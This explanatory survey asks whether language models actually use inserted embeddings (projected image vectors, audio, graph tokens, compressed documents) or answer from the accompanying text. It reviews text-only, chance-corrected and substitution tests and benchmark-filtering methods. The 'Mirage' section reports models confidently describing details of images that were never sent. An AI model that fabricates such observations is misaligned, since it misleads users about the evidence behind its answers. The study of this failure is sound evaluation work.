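# Whether language models use embeddings inserted into their input or fall back on the accompanying text

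## How vectors that are not words enter a language model, and what it means to use them

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of text and predicts what comes next. The network processes text only as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and vectors from other sources can be placed in the same sequence. A separate network can turn a photograph, a sound recording, a protein, a node in a citation network or a long document into vectors of the right size for the language model. An inserted embedding is a vector in the model's input sequence that is not the embedding of any word in its vocabulary.

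A question in words usually accompanies an inserted embedding, often along with answer options, instructions or a description. This text may hint at the answer strongly enough that the model gets it right without using the embedding, so a correct answer alone isn't enough to tell which source the model used. Researchers have devised several tests to find out, and what those tests can prove depends on how the vectors enter the model.

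### Tokens, embeddings and attention

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, called a token embedding, for each vocabulary entry. In the smallest version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers. After the lookup, the model computes only on the vectors.

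*Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the rest of the network as a stack of layers (32 of them in that Llama model), each with two steps. One is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. The other is attention, in which positions exchange information. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares each position's query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values. In symbols this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d + Mask)V, where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values, d is their width, and Mask blocks later positions. The last layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks one, appends it and repeats.

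After the embedding lookup, a language model processes vectors the same way whether or not they came from the embedding table, so other vectors can be inserted into the input. Later positions can attend to an inserted vector, but the weight they give it depends on what the model has learned and on the rest of the input, and can be large or close to zero.

### From a photograph to an answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents LLaVA, a model that serves as a simple example. One photograph in its training data shows people in an underground garage trying to fit their suitcases into a black SUV. The photograph is paired with a question about what type of vehicle it shows.

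The photograph first goes through an encoder, here the image half of CLIP, a network already trained on pictures and captions. The encoder outputs a grid of vectors, each representing a patch of the picture. These vectors have the wrong length for the language model, and they represent information differently from its token embeddings. A projector fixes both problems. In its simplest form it maps each encoder vector v to Wv + b, where W is a learned matrix with as many rows as a token embedding has numbers, and b is a learned vector. (LLaVA leaves out b.) Many systems use a small multilayer network instead. *Hierarchical Embedding Fusion for Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2026) uses one that computes W₂·GELU(W₁v + b₁) + b₂, where GELU is a smooth nonlinear function. The Qwen3-VL image-and-text models (Qwen, 2025) use a two-layer network that also merges each 2×2 block of encoder vectors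 into one.

The prompt contains a placeholder where the image belongs. Software looks up the embeddings of the ordinary words and replaces the placeholder with the projected image vectors. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) writes the result as a single list, [p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₙ], where p are the projected image vectors and e are the token embeddings. The model then processes both kinds of vector in the same way, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) also says of Qwen 2.5 VL, an earlier model in the Qwen series.

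The model then answers that the image features a black sport utility vehicle. As it produces each token, attention can draw on the image vectors, the question and the answer so far. Training raises the product of the probabilities p(xᵢ | image, question, earlier answer tokens) over all tokens xᵢ of the correct answer. This objective has no term for whether the answer came from the image vectors or the text, which is one reason a model may end up ignoring the vectors.

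Systems differ in which parts are trained. Liu and colleagues train LLaVA in two stages, keeping the encoder frozen throughout. In the first, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions, they update only W. In the second, on 158,000 generated conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions, they update both W and the language model. Qwen's training also starts with the projector alone, for about 67 billion tokens, but then updates every part, including the encoder, for roughly two trillion more. Krojer and colleagues trained nine models in which only the projector learns. In a setup like theirs, the language model has not been trained on images, so the projector has to produce vectors that a network trained on text can already use.

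### Soft prompts, graph tokens, compressed documents and activation readers

A soft prompt is a set of vectors trained directly, without an encoder. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put a handful of these vectors before the embedded text and adjusted them by gradient descent until a frozen model gave the right answers on a task's training examples. They call this method prompt tuning. For their largest model, which has 11 billion parameters, five such vectors contain 20,480 trainable numbers. Apart from traces of the class labels used as starting values, they could not interpret the trained vectors. The same soft prompt precedes every input of a task, so it carries information about the task, whereas the image vectors in LLaVA carry information about one particular picture. Since a soft prompt does not represent a particular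 item that the model could misread, a model uses its soft prompt if the prompt changes the model's behaviour.

Graph tokens represent a node of a network or its neighbourhood. In *LLaGA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a node might be a scientific paper and its links the citations. An off-the-shelf text encoder turns each paper's text into a vector. One of LLaGA's two templates then lists the paper, ten sampled neighbours and ten neighbours of each of those, which makes 111 positions, with zeros where a paper has too few neighbours. Each vector also gets a code for its place in this tree. A small multilayer projector, the only part that is trained, maps the vectors to the language model's space, and they replace a placeholder in the question.

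Retrieval systems look up relevant documents and add them to the prompt. Long documents take a lot of computation to process, so some systems compress them into vectors. *xRAG* (2024) replaces the whole document with one projected vector, which shortens the input from |D| + |q| tokens (document plus question) to 1 + |q|. In *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed* (2026), a compressor network processes the document followed by special compression tokens, whose number grows with the document's length. The system stores the final-layer vectors at those positions and later gives them to the answering model in place of the document. *Rethinking Soft Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) first trains the parts that produce the vectors while the answering model stays frozen. It then trains the answering model to use the vectors, which suggests that the designers did not assume good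 vectors would be enough.

An activation reader is a language model that receives another model's internal vectors and describes them or answers questions about them. Krojer and colleagues mention two such methods, LatentQA and Patchscopes, among tools for interpreting what models represent. With an activation reader, the "encoder" is the model under study, and the accompanying text is the investigator's question about it.

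Some systems also write vectors into deeper layers. Prefix tuning, a relative of prompt tuning, puts trainable vectors in front of the sequence at every layer. Qwen3-VL takes features from three levels of its image encoder, projects each set separately and adds the results to the language model's internal vectors in its first three layers. This method adapts DeepStack, an earlier design that feeds higher-resolution crops of the picture into successive layers. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of DeepStack in which a square photograph supplies 576 vectors at the input and four further groups of 576 at deeper layers. An experimenter who blanks only the input vectors therefore leaves most of the picture in place. Du and colleagues also found that when the input and deeper vectors disagree, some models answer from the input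 vectors and others from the deeper ones, so the design alone doesn't determine which a model uses.

### Five claims about use

To say that a model "uses" or "understands" an inserted embedding can mean at least five things, and evidence for one is often offered as evidence for another:

1. The vector contains the information.
2. The model can read that information, meaning that its answers can change with what the vector represents.
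3. The model does read it when the text already suggests an answer.
4. The model follows it when the text disagrees.
5. The model can apply it to tasks on which nobody trained it.

To find out whether a vector contains some information, researchers can examine the vector alone, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained on the vectors to predict some property. In *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) did something similar by training separate graph networks on LLaGA's graph tokens to predict which nodes are linked. These networks did about as well as ones trained on the encoder's own output, so the information had survived the projector. The experiment did not involve the language model. Krojer and colleagues likewise found matching text descriptions for most of the image vectors they examined, but they state that they did not study whether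 those contents affect the model's answers.

A test of whether the model can read the vector needs a question whose wording doesn't hint at the answer. For the garage photograph, "How many people are in this picture?" would work reasonably well. If the answers track the true count over many pictures, the model can read counts from the vector.

Now suppose the question is "What are these travellers loading into their SUV?" Luggage is a fair guess without any picture, so a model that can count people in a photograph may still ignore the photograph here and give the same answer. If the model says "luggage" with the picture removed, the text was sufficient, but that does not prove the model ignored the picture when it had one, because it could have reached the same answer from either.

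A conflict between the picture and the text can help show which one the model used, but some answers reveal more than others. Suppose the prompt includes a caption claiming that the people are unloading groceries. If the model still answers "suitcases", it must have got that from the picture or from a strong prior about garages, which is why such tests need many items. If it answers "groceries", it may never have read the picture, or it may have read it and followed the caption. Following the caption is not always a mistake, since the user may know something that a blurry photograph doesn't show. An input can also override another in a conflict without being needed for most answers. In the DeepStack model that Du and colleagues tested, the deeper image vectors override the input vectors when the two conflict, yet blanking the deeper vectors lowers accuracy by at most 3.45 percentage points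 on questions about object attributes. Their conflict was between two copies of an image, but the same logic applies to a conflict between an image and text.

Applying the information to new tasks is the most demanding of the five. A model could learn a direct mapping from certain vectors to certain label names and do very well on the task where it learned those labels. Zhang and colleagues suspect that LLaGA does this. To check, they keep the graph tokens the same and change the request, for instance by asking for a paper's least probable category instead of its actual one.

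Success at a harder item on the list implies success at some of the easier ones. A model that reliably answers new kinds of question from a vector must be able to read it, and the vector must contain the information. Failure implies much less, because a model that fails on a reworded task may have read the vector but misunderstood the request.

### The test conditions

Most experiments on this subject compare two or more of the following conditions. The examples use the garage photograph and the question about what the travellers are loading.

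| Condition | What the model receives | Example | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | The inserted embedding and text that agrees with it | The photograph and the question | None by itself; it supplies the baseline. With a new kind of task in the text, it bears on whether the model can apply the information beyond its training |
| Text only | The same text with the embedding removed | The question alone | Whether a correct answer to the full input can count as evidence that the model read the embedding |
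| Embedding only | The embedding and a request that contains no clue | The photograph and "Describe this" | Whether the vector contains the information and the model can read it |
| Substituted embedding | The same text with noise, a blank or another item's embedding | The question and a photograph of a kitchen | Whether the model reads the embedding when the text already suggests an answer |
| Contradicting text | The embedding and text that states something else | The photograph and a caption about groceries | Whether the model follows the embedding when the text disagrees |

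The "embedding only" condition still includes some text, because the model needs a question to answer. In practice, experimenters cut this text down until it carries no information about the item. The table does not cover probes, because a probing experiment doesn't use the language model's answer.

### Text as a channel and text as content

The text-only condition removes different information in different systems, and graph models are the clearest example. In LLaGA, a text encoder processes a paper's title and abstract, which reach the language model only as vectors. The ordinary words in the prompt are the question and the list of categories. GraphGPT and TEA-GLM, two other graph models that Zhang and colleagues tested, insert graph tokens but also give the central node's text in words.

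Removing the graph tokens therefore tests different things in LLaGA and GraphGPT. Without them, LLaGA has no information about the paper, so any score above chance comes from the question, the category names and patterns learned in training. GraphGPT still has the node's text, which may well be enough to tell a machine-learning paper from one on cryptography.

Substitution is also hard to interpret, because swapping one paper's graph tokens for another's changes both the encoded text and the encoded citation links. If LLaGA's answer changes, the model used the vectors, but perhaps only for the wording of an abstract that could have been given in plain text. Testing whether the links matter requires changing them while keeping the papers' text the same, as Zhang and colleagues did in a separate experiment. Document compressors such as the one in *xRAG* are the extreme case, because everything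 in the inserted embedding came from text and the only accompanying text is the question.

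## Removing the embedding and asking the question anyway

The simplest way to find out whether a model needs a picture to answer a question is to remove the picture and ask the question anyway. This text-only test compares the model's accuracy with and without the inserted embeddings. The text-only ratio is the accuracy without them divided by the accuracy with them. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly with pictures and 45% without them has a ratio of 75%. The same test works for sound clips and for activation readers, where an investigator's question may also hint at the answer.

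*All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of test to earlier work in two fields. In natural language inference, a system has to decide whether one sentence supports another. Classifiers that saw only the second sentence still reached high accuracy, because its wording contained clues to the answer. In visual question answering, systems could often answer a question about a picture from the question alone.

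### Answers about pictures that nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, first checked whether models notice a missing picture. Their test set, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", in 20 categories. They sent each question with no image and no warning that one was missing. A reply counted as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details in over 60% of cases on average. When the researchers added a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to 90–100%.

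Some of the replies were very specific. Gemini-3-Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a histology slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Tests on other questions found similar results. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) measured mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0% for 14 models. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) collected 31,248 text-only answers from 28 models, and only 9.2% of the answers acknowledged that a necessary image was missing.

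A high mirage rate shows that a model doesn't report a missing picture, but it gives little evidence of what the model does with a picture it has received. Training can also change the rate, for instance by pairing questions with blank or wrong images and rewarding the model for refusing to answer.

Asadi and colleagues then measured the accuracy of four leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) on six benchmarks, three general and three medical, with and without the images or video frames. They call the share of accuracy kept without the visual input the mirage score. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. Averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

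Asadi and colleagues also state that every model kept more than half of its accuracy on every benchmark without images (a ratio above 50%). Counts elsewhere in the paper contain two exceptions, perhaps because those counts come from a separate run. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, Gemini-3-Pro answered 758 of the 2,000 questions (37.9%) correctly without images and 77.8% with them, so it kept slightly under half of its accuracy. The other exception is the same model's result on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark.

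The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with about 3 billion parameters, to test how well it could answer questions about chest X-rays without the images. They used 100,000 questions from the public training set of ReXVQA, a large benchmark of such questions, and removed every X-ray. On the benchmark's private test set, the model outscored all the leading image models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have already memorised the test questions.

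This model never received an X-ray, so its accuracy must come from medical knowledge and from patterns that the training and test questions share. The radiologists presumably had not practised on 100,000 questions from the same source. The result is therefore strong evidence against the benchmark, but it does little to show who reads X-rays better.

The wording of a text-only test also affects accuracy. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without images, either with no comment or with an instruction saying that the image was missing and asking for a best guess. Accuracy was lower with the instruction on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, the model did better without the instruction in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

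Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that behaves as though it has an image can exploit hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing openly. They acknowledge that this is an inference, and the instruction to guess may have just made the model more cautious. In either case, a benchmark designer who screens questions by telling a model to guess will probably miss some that a model can answer from the text alone. The prompts for several benchmarks also named the dataset, which raised Gemini-3-Pro's text-only accuracy on the two benchmarks where the researchers checked. Some of the text-only score may therefore come from benchmark material in the models' training data.

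### Sound clips, whole and in pieces

Foo and colleagues ran the text-only test on eight audio-language models and three benchmarks, MMAU, MMAR and MMAU-Pro. They omitted the audio rather than replacing it with silence, because silence can affect a model's answers. The text-only ratio, which they call the text-prior rate, averaged 65.1% on MMAU, 60.5% on MMAR and 72.1% on MMAU-Pro. One MMAU question asks for the source of "the moo sound", so a model can guess the answer from the text.

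They also tested the text-only language model from which each audio model was built. On MMAU, the text-only models scored 37.4% on average, while the audio models scored 44.6% without audio. Training with audio had apparently made the models better at answering without it, possibly because the training questions resembled the benchmark's and the models learned their patterns, much as the ReXVQA model did.

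The benefit of audio varied with the type of question. Audio raised scores by 27.7 percentage points on MMAU's speech questions and 18.8 on its music questions, but by only 2.9 on MMAU-Pro's sound questions. On MMAU-Pro's open-ended questions, models scored slightly higher without audio (67.9%) than with it (66.0%).

Foo and colleagues then cut each clip into equal pieces and asked the same question about each piece. The table gives average accuracy on MMAU for half-clips. Its last column shows how much of the improvement over text alone the half-clips recovered.

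| MMAU questions | No audio | Half the clip | Full clip | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 47.2% | 68.3% | 72.8% | 82% |
| Music | 47.1% | 64.6% | 65.9% | 93% |
| Speech | 39.5% | 57.5% | 67.2% | 65% |

Half a clip is often enough to answer the questions, though less so for speech. A model that answers from half a clip is still using audio, so this result is about how much of the recording the questions require.

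Foo and colleagues make the stronger claim that only 3.0–4.2% of the questions that needed audio needed the entire clip. They counted a question as answerable from a fragment if the model got it right with any one of the fragments, so lucky guesses could count. With five fragments and four answer options, independent random guesses would include at least one correct answer 76% of the time. The averages in the table don't have this flaw, because they count every fragment's answer.

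### Correcting for chance

Guessing also inflates the text-only ratio. Suppose a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly with the image and 50% without it. The ratio is 50/70, or 71%. Random guessing would get 25% right in both conditions, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to (50 − 25)/(70 − 25), or 56%.

If the model either can answer a question or picks at random, the corrected ratio compares the share of questions it can answer without the image to the share it can answer with it. A score of 50% without the image means it can answer a third of the questions and guesses the rest, since a third plus a quarter of the remaining two thirds is a half. A score of 70% with the image means it can answer 60%. The corrected ratio is a third divided by 60%, or about 56%.

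*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form of the corrected ratio, (a_blind − c)/(a_image − c), where a_blind and a_image are the accuracies without and with the image, and c is the accuracy that random choice would give. The table applies this formula to the paper's results for one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and to some of the results above. The audio figures are averages over eight models, and the MicroVQA row assumes five options per question.

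| Benchmark | Source | With input | Without | Chance | Ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK (images) | Ye and colleagues | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 83% | 27% |
| MathVerse, multiple choice (images) | Ye and colleagues | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 85% | 66% |
| MMStar (images) | Ye and colleagues | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 47% | −3% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 (images) | Asadi and colleagues | 61.5% | 43.8% | 20.0% | 71% | 57% |
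| MMAU (audio) | Foo and colleagues | 68.6% | 44.6% | 25.0% | 65% | 45% |
| MMAR (audio) | Foo and colleagues | 56.5% | 34.2% | 25.0% | 61% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro, multiple choice (audio) | Foo and colleagues | 50.0% | 36.0% | 25.9% | 72% | 42% |

BLINK and MathVerse look similar until the scores are corrected for guessing. Guessing would account for most of the model's text-only score on BLINK, whereas on MathVerse the text did help. On MMStar, the model without images did no better than chance.

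The correction matters most when there are few options. VQA-RAD, one of the three medical benchmarks in *Mirage*, consists entirely of yes-or-no questions in the version that Asadi and colleagues used. A model that scored 80% with the images and 50% by guessing without them would have an uncorrected ratio of 62.5%, despite getting no help from the text.

Averages also hide large differences between models. On MMAU, Audio-Flamingo-3 scored 75.0% with audio and 60.9% without it, for a corrected ratio of 72%. DeSTA-2.5 scored 65.2% and 28.1%, for a corrected ratio of 8%. Audio-Flamingo-3 could answer much of the benchmark from the text alone, but DeSTA-2.5 could not.

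Correcting for chance does not always give a clear result. For HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions with free-form answers, Ye and colleagues report 79% if chance is zero and −26% if it is one half. The corrected ratio is also unstable when accuracy with the image is close to chance, because its denominator is then close to zero. One model scored 2.6 points above chance with images, and its corrected ratio was about −2.4, with a 95% interval from −18 to 6.5.

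Random choice is also the wrong baseline for a model that tends to choose one answer position. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave models the four options of Ukrainian judicial exam questions without the questions themselves. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, above the 25% expected from random choice, because it chose option A 92% of the time and A was correct more often than the other letters. Ovcharov corrects for this by putting the correct answer in each position in turn and averaging the four accuracies, so that a model that chooses by position alone scores exactly 25%.

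### What a high ratio leaves open

Even after correction, a high text-only ratio shows that the wording of the questions supplies many of the answers, which makes the benchmark a weak test of vision or hearing. But, as with the question about the travellers' luggage, it does not show that the model ignored the picture when it had one. Asadi and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that models never use images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) similarly treats the comparison with text-only answers as a proxy, and uses probes to try to predict it from the model's internal vectors.

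Results from closed models are also harder to apply to inserted embeddings, because the makers of these models don't always disclose how images enter them, or even more basic facts. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) lists 25 models but gives no size for GPT-5, Claude 4.5 or Gemini 2.5. Removing an image from a request tests whether a closed model's answer depends on the image, but doesn't show whether the image would have entered as projected vectors at the input, as in LLaVA, or by some other route.

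The gain from adding the picture is more informative than the ratio. Of 100 questions in the earlier example, the model gets 50 right without the picture and 70 right with it. If we ignore random variation between runs, the picture must have turned at least 20 wrong answers into right ones. The number could be as high as 50 if the picture also turned 30 right answers into wrong ones. Finding the actual number requires a record of how the model did on each question with and without the picture.

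Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right from the text alone. If adding the picture leaves those 50 right and corrects 20 of the other 50, the model succeeds on 100% of the first group and 40% of the second. If it instead gets 35 right in each group with the picture, the totals and the text-only ratio are the same, but it succeeds on 70% of both groups. In the second case, whether the text pointed to the right answer made no difference, as one would expect from a model that answers from the picture.

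The first pattern suggests that the model relies on the text, but it could also arise because questions that are easy to answer from their wording may also be easy to answer from the picture.

Foo and colleagues counted which questions models answered correctly with and without audio. Across the three benchmarks, models answered 26.2–39.5% of questions correctly both ways and another 22.2–30.4% only with audio. On MMAU, these shares were 39.5% and 29.1%, and text-only accuracy was 44.6%. With audio, models therefore answered correctly about 89% of the MMAU questions they had gotten right from text alone and 53% of those they had missed. Guessing again on the missed questions would have succeeded only 25% of the time, so the models must have used the audio on many of them, even though they kept 65% of their MMAU accuracy without it.

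Cheng and Lerch (2026), in *Don't CLAP*, applied the same split to music. They wrote captions for 400 ten-second recordings, each linking two instruments to a property apiece, such as "a distorted guitar and a clean piano". They then swapped the properties to produce a false caption with exactly the same words. Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model, had to tell the true caption from the false one, and random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The model's accuracy was 0.644 without the audio and only 0.681 with it.

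The results for each property are more interesting than the total. Agreement here means Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when the choices with and without audio match no more often than their accuracies would predict, and 1 when the choices are identical.

| What the caption swap changed | Without audio | With audio | With audio, where the text-only choice was right | With audio, where it was wrong | Agreement |
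|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timbre | 0.682 | 0.639 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Which instrument leads | 0.679 | 0.720 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Which instrument enters first | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

Adding the audio raised accuracy most on order of entry and lowered it on timbre. Splitting the questions by whether the model's text-only preference was right suggests almost the opposite about where the audio helped. On order of entry, the model mostly repeated its text-only preference, and it was usually wrong when that preference was wrong. On timbre, its choices with audio were almost unrelated to its text-only choices and were right a little over 60% of the time whether the text-only choice was right or wrong, so the model was probably getting some information about timbre from the sound.

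Cheng and Lerch changed the question format between conditions, which weakens the comparison. With audio, the model answered yes or no to one caption at a time, whereas without audio it chose between two captions, so some of the disagreement may come from the format. A follow-up experiment paired each recording with a version in which the other instrument entered first. Each caption was true of one version and false of the other, so a preference for one caption's text could not improve the score. Qwen2-Audio scored 0.537 on these pairs, close to chance, although the edited recordings also differ from the originals in other ways.

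Two recent studies go further by comparing results item by item. *HumanVQA* (2026) asked 960 questions with and without images, then repeated its analysis for each model using only the questions that model had missed without the image. To account for some questions being easier than others, it also compared its results with a baseline that shuffles a model's right and wrong answers among questions that people find equally hard and that had the same text-only outcome. The accuracy of GPT-6-Luna, a recent model, rose from 54.3% without images to 88.4% with them. Images clearly mattered to that model, even though the uncorrected ratio of its text-only accuracy to its accuracy with images is 61%.

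Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, use many models' answers to estimate how likely a correct answer is with the text alone, the image alone, both and neither. They measure how much a question needs both inputs by how far its success rate with both exceeds the higher of its two single-input rates. In one of their examples, a question asks the colour of a sidewalk. The image shows the colour, but "gray" is a good guess without it. They warn that the results depend on which models supply the answers. If none of the models can read charts, adding a necessary chart will not raise their scores, and the question will seem not to need it.

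### Filtering out the questions that text can answer

If text-solvable questions weaken a benchmark, an obvious repair is to remove them. Asadi and colleagues propose a method for this called B-Clean. They first run every model being compared on the full benchmark without images. They then delete each question that at least one model answered correctly, and test all the models with images on the remaining questions. An optional step trains a text-only model on the deleted questions, along with the benchmark's training set if there is one, and removes any further questions that this model can answer.

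They applied the method, without the optional step, to GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. It removed about three quarters of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini-2.5-Pro, before and after | Gemini-3-Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
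| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The scores after cleaning test, question by question, whether the models use the images. No model had answered any of the remaining questions correctly without images, yet with images all three got about 70% of the MMMU-Pro questions right. They could not have done that if they had ignored the images. Scores on MicroVQA were much lower, and GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The filter keeps only questions that every model got wrong from the text alone, so a model that repeats its text-only answers when given the images will score below chance. GPT-5.1 may have done this, but the remaining questions may also just be hard, with tempting wrong options.

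Deleting every question that any model gets right also deletes many questions that a model guessed by luck. If three models chose at random among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%, of the questions. With five options, the figure is 49%. Many of the questions B-Clean removed could therefore have been good ones, and adding more models to the comparison would remove more of them.

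A majority vote discards fewer good questions. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, filtered a reading test by removing questions that at least two of three models could answer without the passage. Guessing alone would have removed 15.6% of the questions, but the filter removed 49.7%, so most of the deletions were due to real clues. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) instead averages over a larger group of models and removes a question if their mean score without the image is at least two thirds.

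Whatever the voting rule, a filter built with some models may miss questions that other models can answer without the image. MMMU-Pro already excluded questions that text-only models could answer, but Eltahir and colleagues found that nine image models still scored between 21.6% and 33.0% on its ten-option version without images, where chance is 10%.

Ovcharov's experiment on the judicial exam shows how much models can differ. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each question eight times, seeing only the options in random order, and Ovcharov removed every question it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, slightly below chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%, also without seeing the questions. The experiment involved no inserted embeddings, but the result is relevant to B-Clean because questions that one generation of models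 cannot answer from text may be easy for the next.

Filtering can also distort the ranking of the models used to filter. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied benchmarks whose makers drop questions that too many models in a panel answer correctly. If the same answers are used for filtering and scoring, a panel member's own vote can lower its score on the remaining questions but never raise it, compared with giving that vote to an outside model.

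B-Clean doesn't quite meet that condition, because it filters on text-only answers but scores answers given with images. Still, Li found on a coding benchmark that the penalty persisted when the same models answered in a different prompt format. When one model family held half the panel's votes, models from that family that weren't on the panel were also at a small disadvantage. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise against comparing models that took part in the cleaning with models that didn't.

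Even among the participating models, changes in rank after cleaning are hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on two of the three benchmarks, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that text-based answers had partly inflated the original rankings. On MedXpertQA-MM, the two models were 0.4 points apart before cleaning and 2 points, or about ten questions, apart after it. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 led by eight points before cleaning and trailed by about five questions after it. The loss of that lead supports their view better than the swap itself does.

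Checking for such effects requires knowing which models did the filtering, and benchmark makers don't always report this. *HumanSightBench* (2026) checked each question without its image and also used models to filter out questions that had become too easy. It does not name the models used for that filtering, and it acknowledges that the filtering's effect on the rankings is unknown.

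## Replacing the embedding with noise, another item or a simpler encoder

Removing a photograph takes away its content, but it also shortens the input and may produce a kind of input that was rare in training. A substitution test avoids this problem by putting other vectors in the same positions and leaving the text unchanged. Suppose a photograph of a kitchen replaces the garage photograph, and the answer about what the travellers are loading changes from "suitcases" to "plates". Apart from random variation between runs, only the new vectors can have caused the change.

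Removing an input and replacing it can give quite different results. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight models yes-or-no questions about findings in chest X-rays. Without the X-ray, Qwen3-VL-32B repeated 64.3% of the answers it had gotten right with the X-ray. When random noise replaced the X-ray, the model answered no every time and repeated at most 41.3% of those correct answers. Gemma-4-26B refused to answer any of these questions without an image. Accuracy after removal depends partly on whether a model guesses or refuses without an image, which reveals little about how it reads a real X-ray.

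### What each replacement controls for

Replacements differ in how much of the original input they preserve.

| Replacement | What it preserves | What it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | The number and positions of the vectors | Everything else, including their size | The model may never have received zeros, or they may have a meaning of their own |
| Noise matched in size | Number, positions and typical magnitude | Any resemblance to an encoded item | The input is still unlike anything in training |
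| The dataset average | What all the items have in common | What distinguishes one item from another | Differences cancel out, so the average is shorter than a real vector unless the experimenter rescales it |
| A dissimilar item | The form of a real input | The content, including the kind of item | The model may notice only that the subject is wrong |
| A similar item | The form and the kind of item | The details of the particular item | The new item may support the same answer |

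LLaGA uses zeros to fill the positions of missing neighbours, so zeros are not a neutral replacement. If an experimenter replaced all of a paper's graph tokens with zeros, the model could treat the paper as having no neighbours rather than as having missing data.

It also matters whether the replacement happens before or after the encoder. The encoder turns a black photograph into ordinary vectors that represent a black picture. Replacing or deleting vectors after the encoder has a different problem, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) deleted a random 75% of the image vectors on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object appears in a picture. The accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and a small Qwen3 model fell by only about 3%, possibly because the remaining vectors contained traces of the deleted patches.

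They therefore took pictures that contained the object and had an image generator replace it with something unrelated, so that the correct answer became no. Six models still answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases. These models were using the pictures, since every model's accuracy fell close to chance without one. The models were probably answering from the rest of the scene, as someone might assume that a picture of a baseball game includes a glove.

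A dissimilar replacement can make a model look better than it is. Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat. Gemma-4-26B mostly declined to answer, usually with the words "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". A model could pass this test by distinguishing X-rays from cats, without being able to recognise any disease. Answers to noise are also hard to interpret, because they may be arbitrary responses to a strange input. The study's image-only classifier, whose answers cannot come from text, answered yes to 76.6% of the questions paired with noise.

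Their main experiment used replacements much closer to the originals. They swapped each X-ray for another patient's, once with the same label for the finding in question and once with the opposite label. A model that read X-rays perfectly would keep all its correct answers after the same-label swap and change all of them after the opposite-label swap. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that changed.

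| System | Same-label X-ray | Opposite-label X-ray | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
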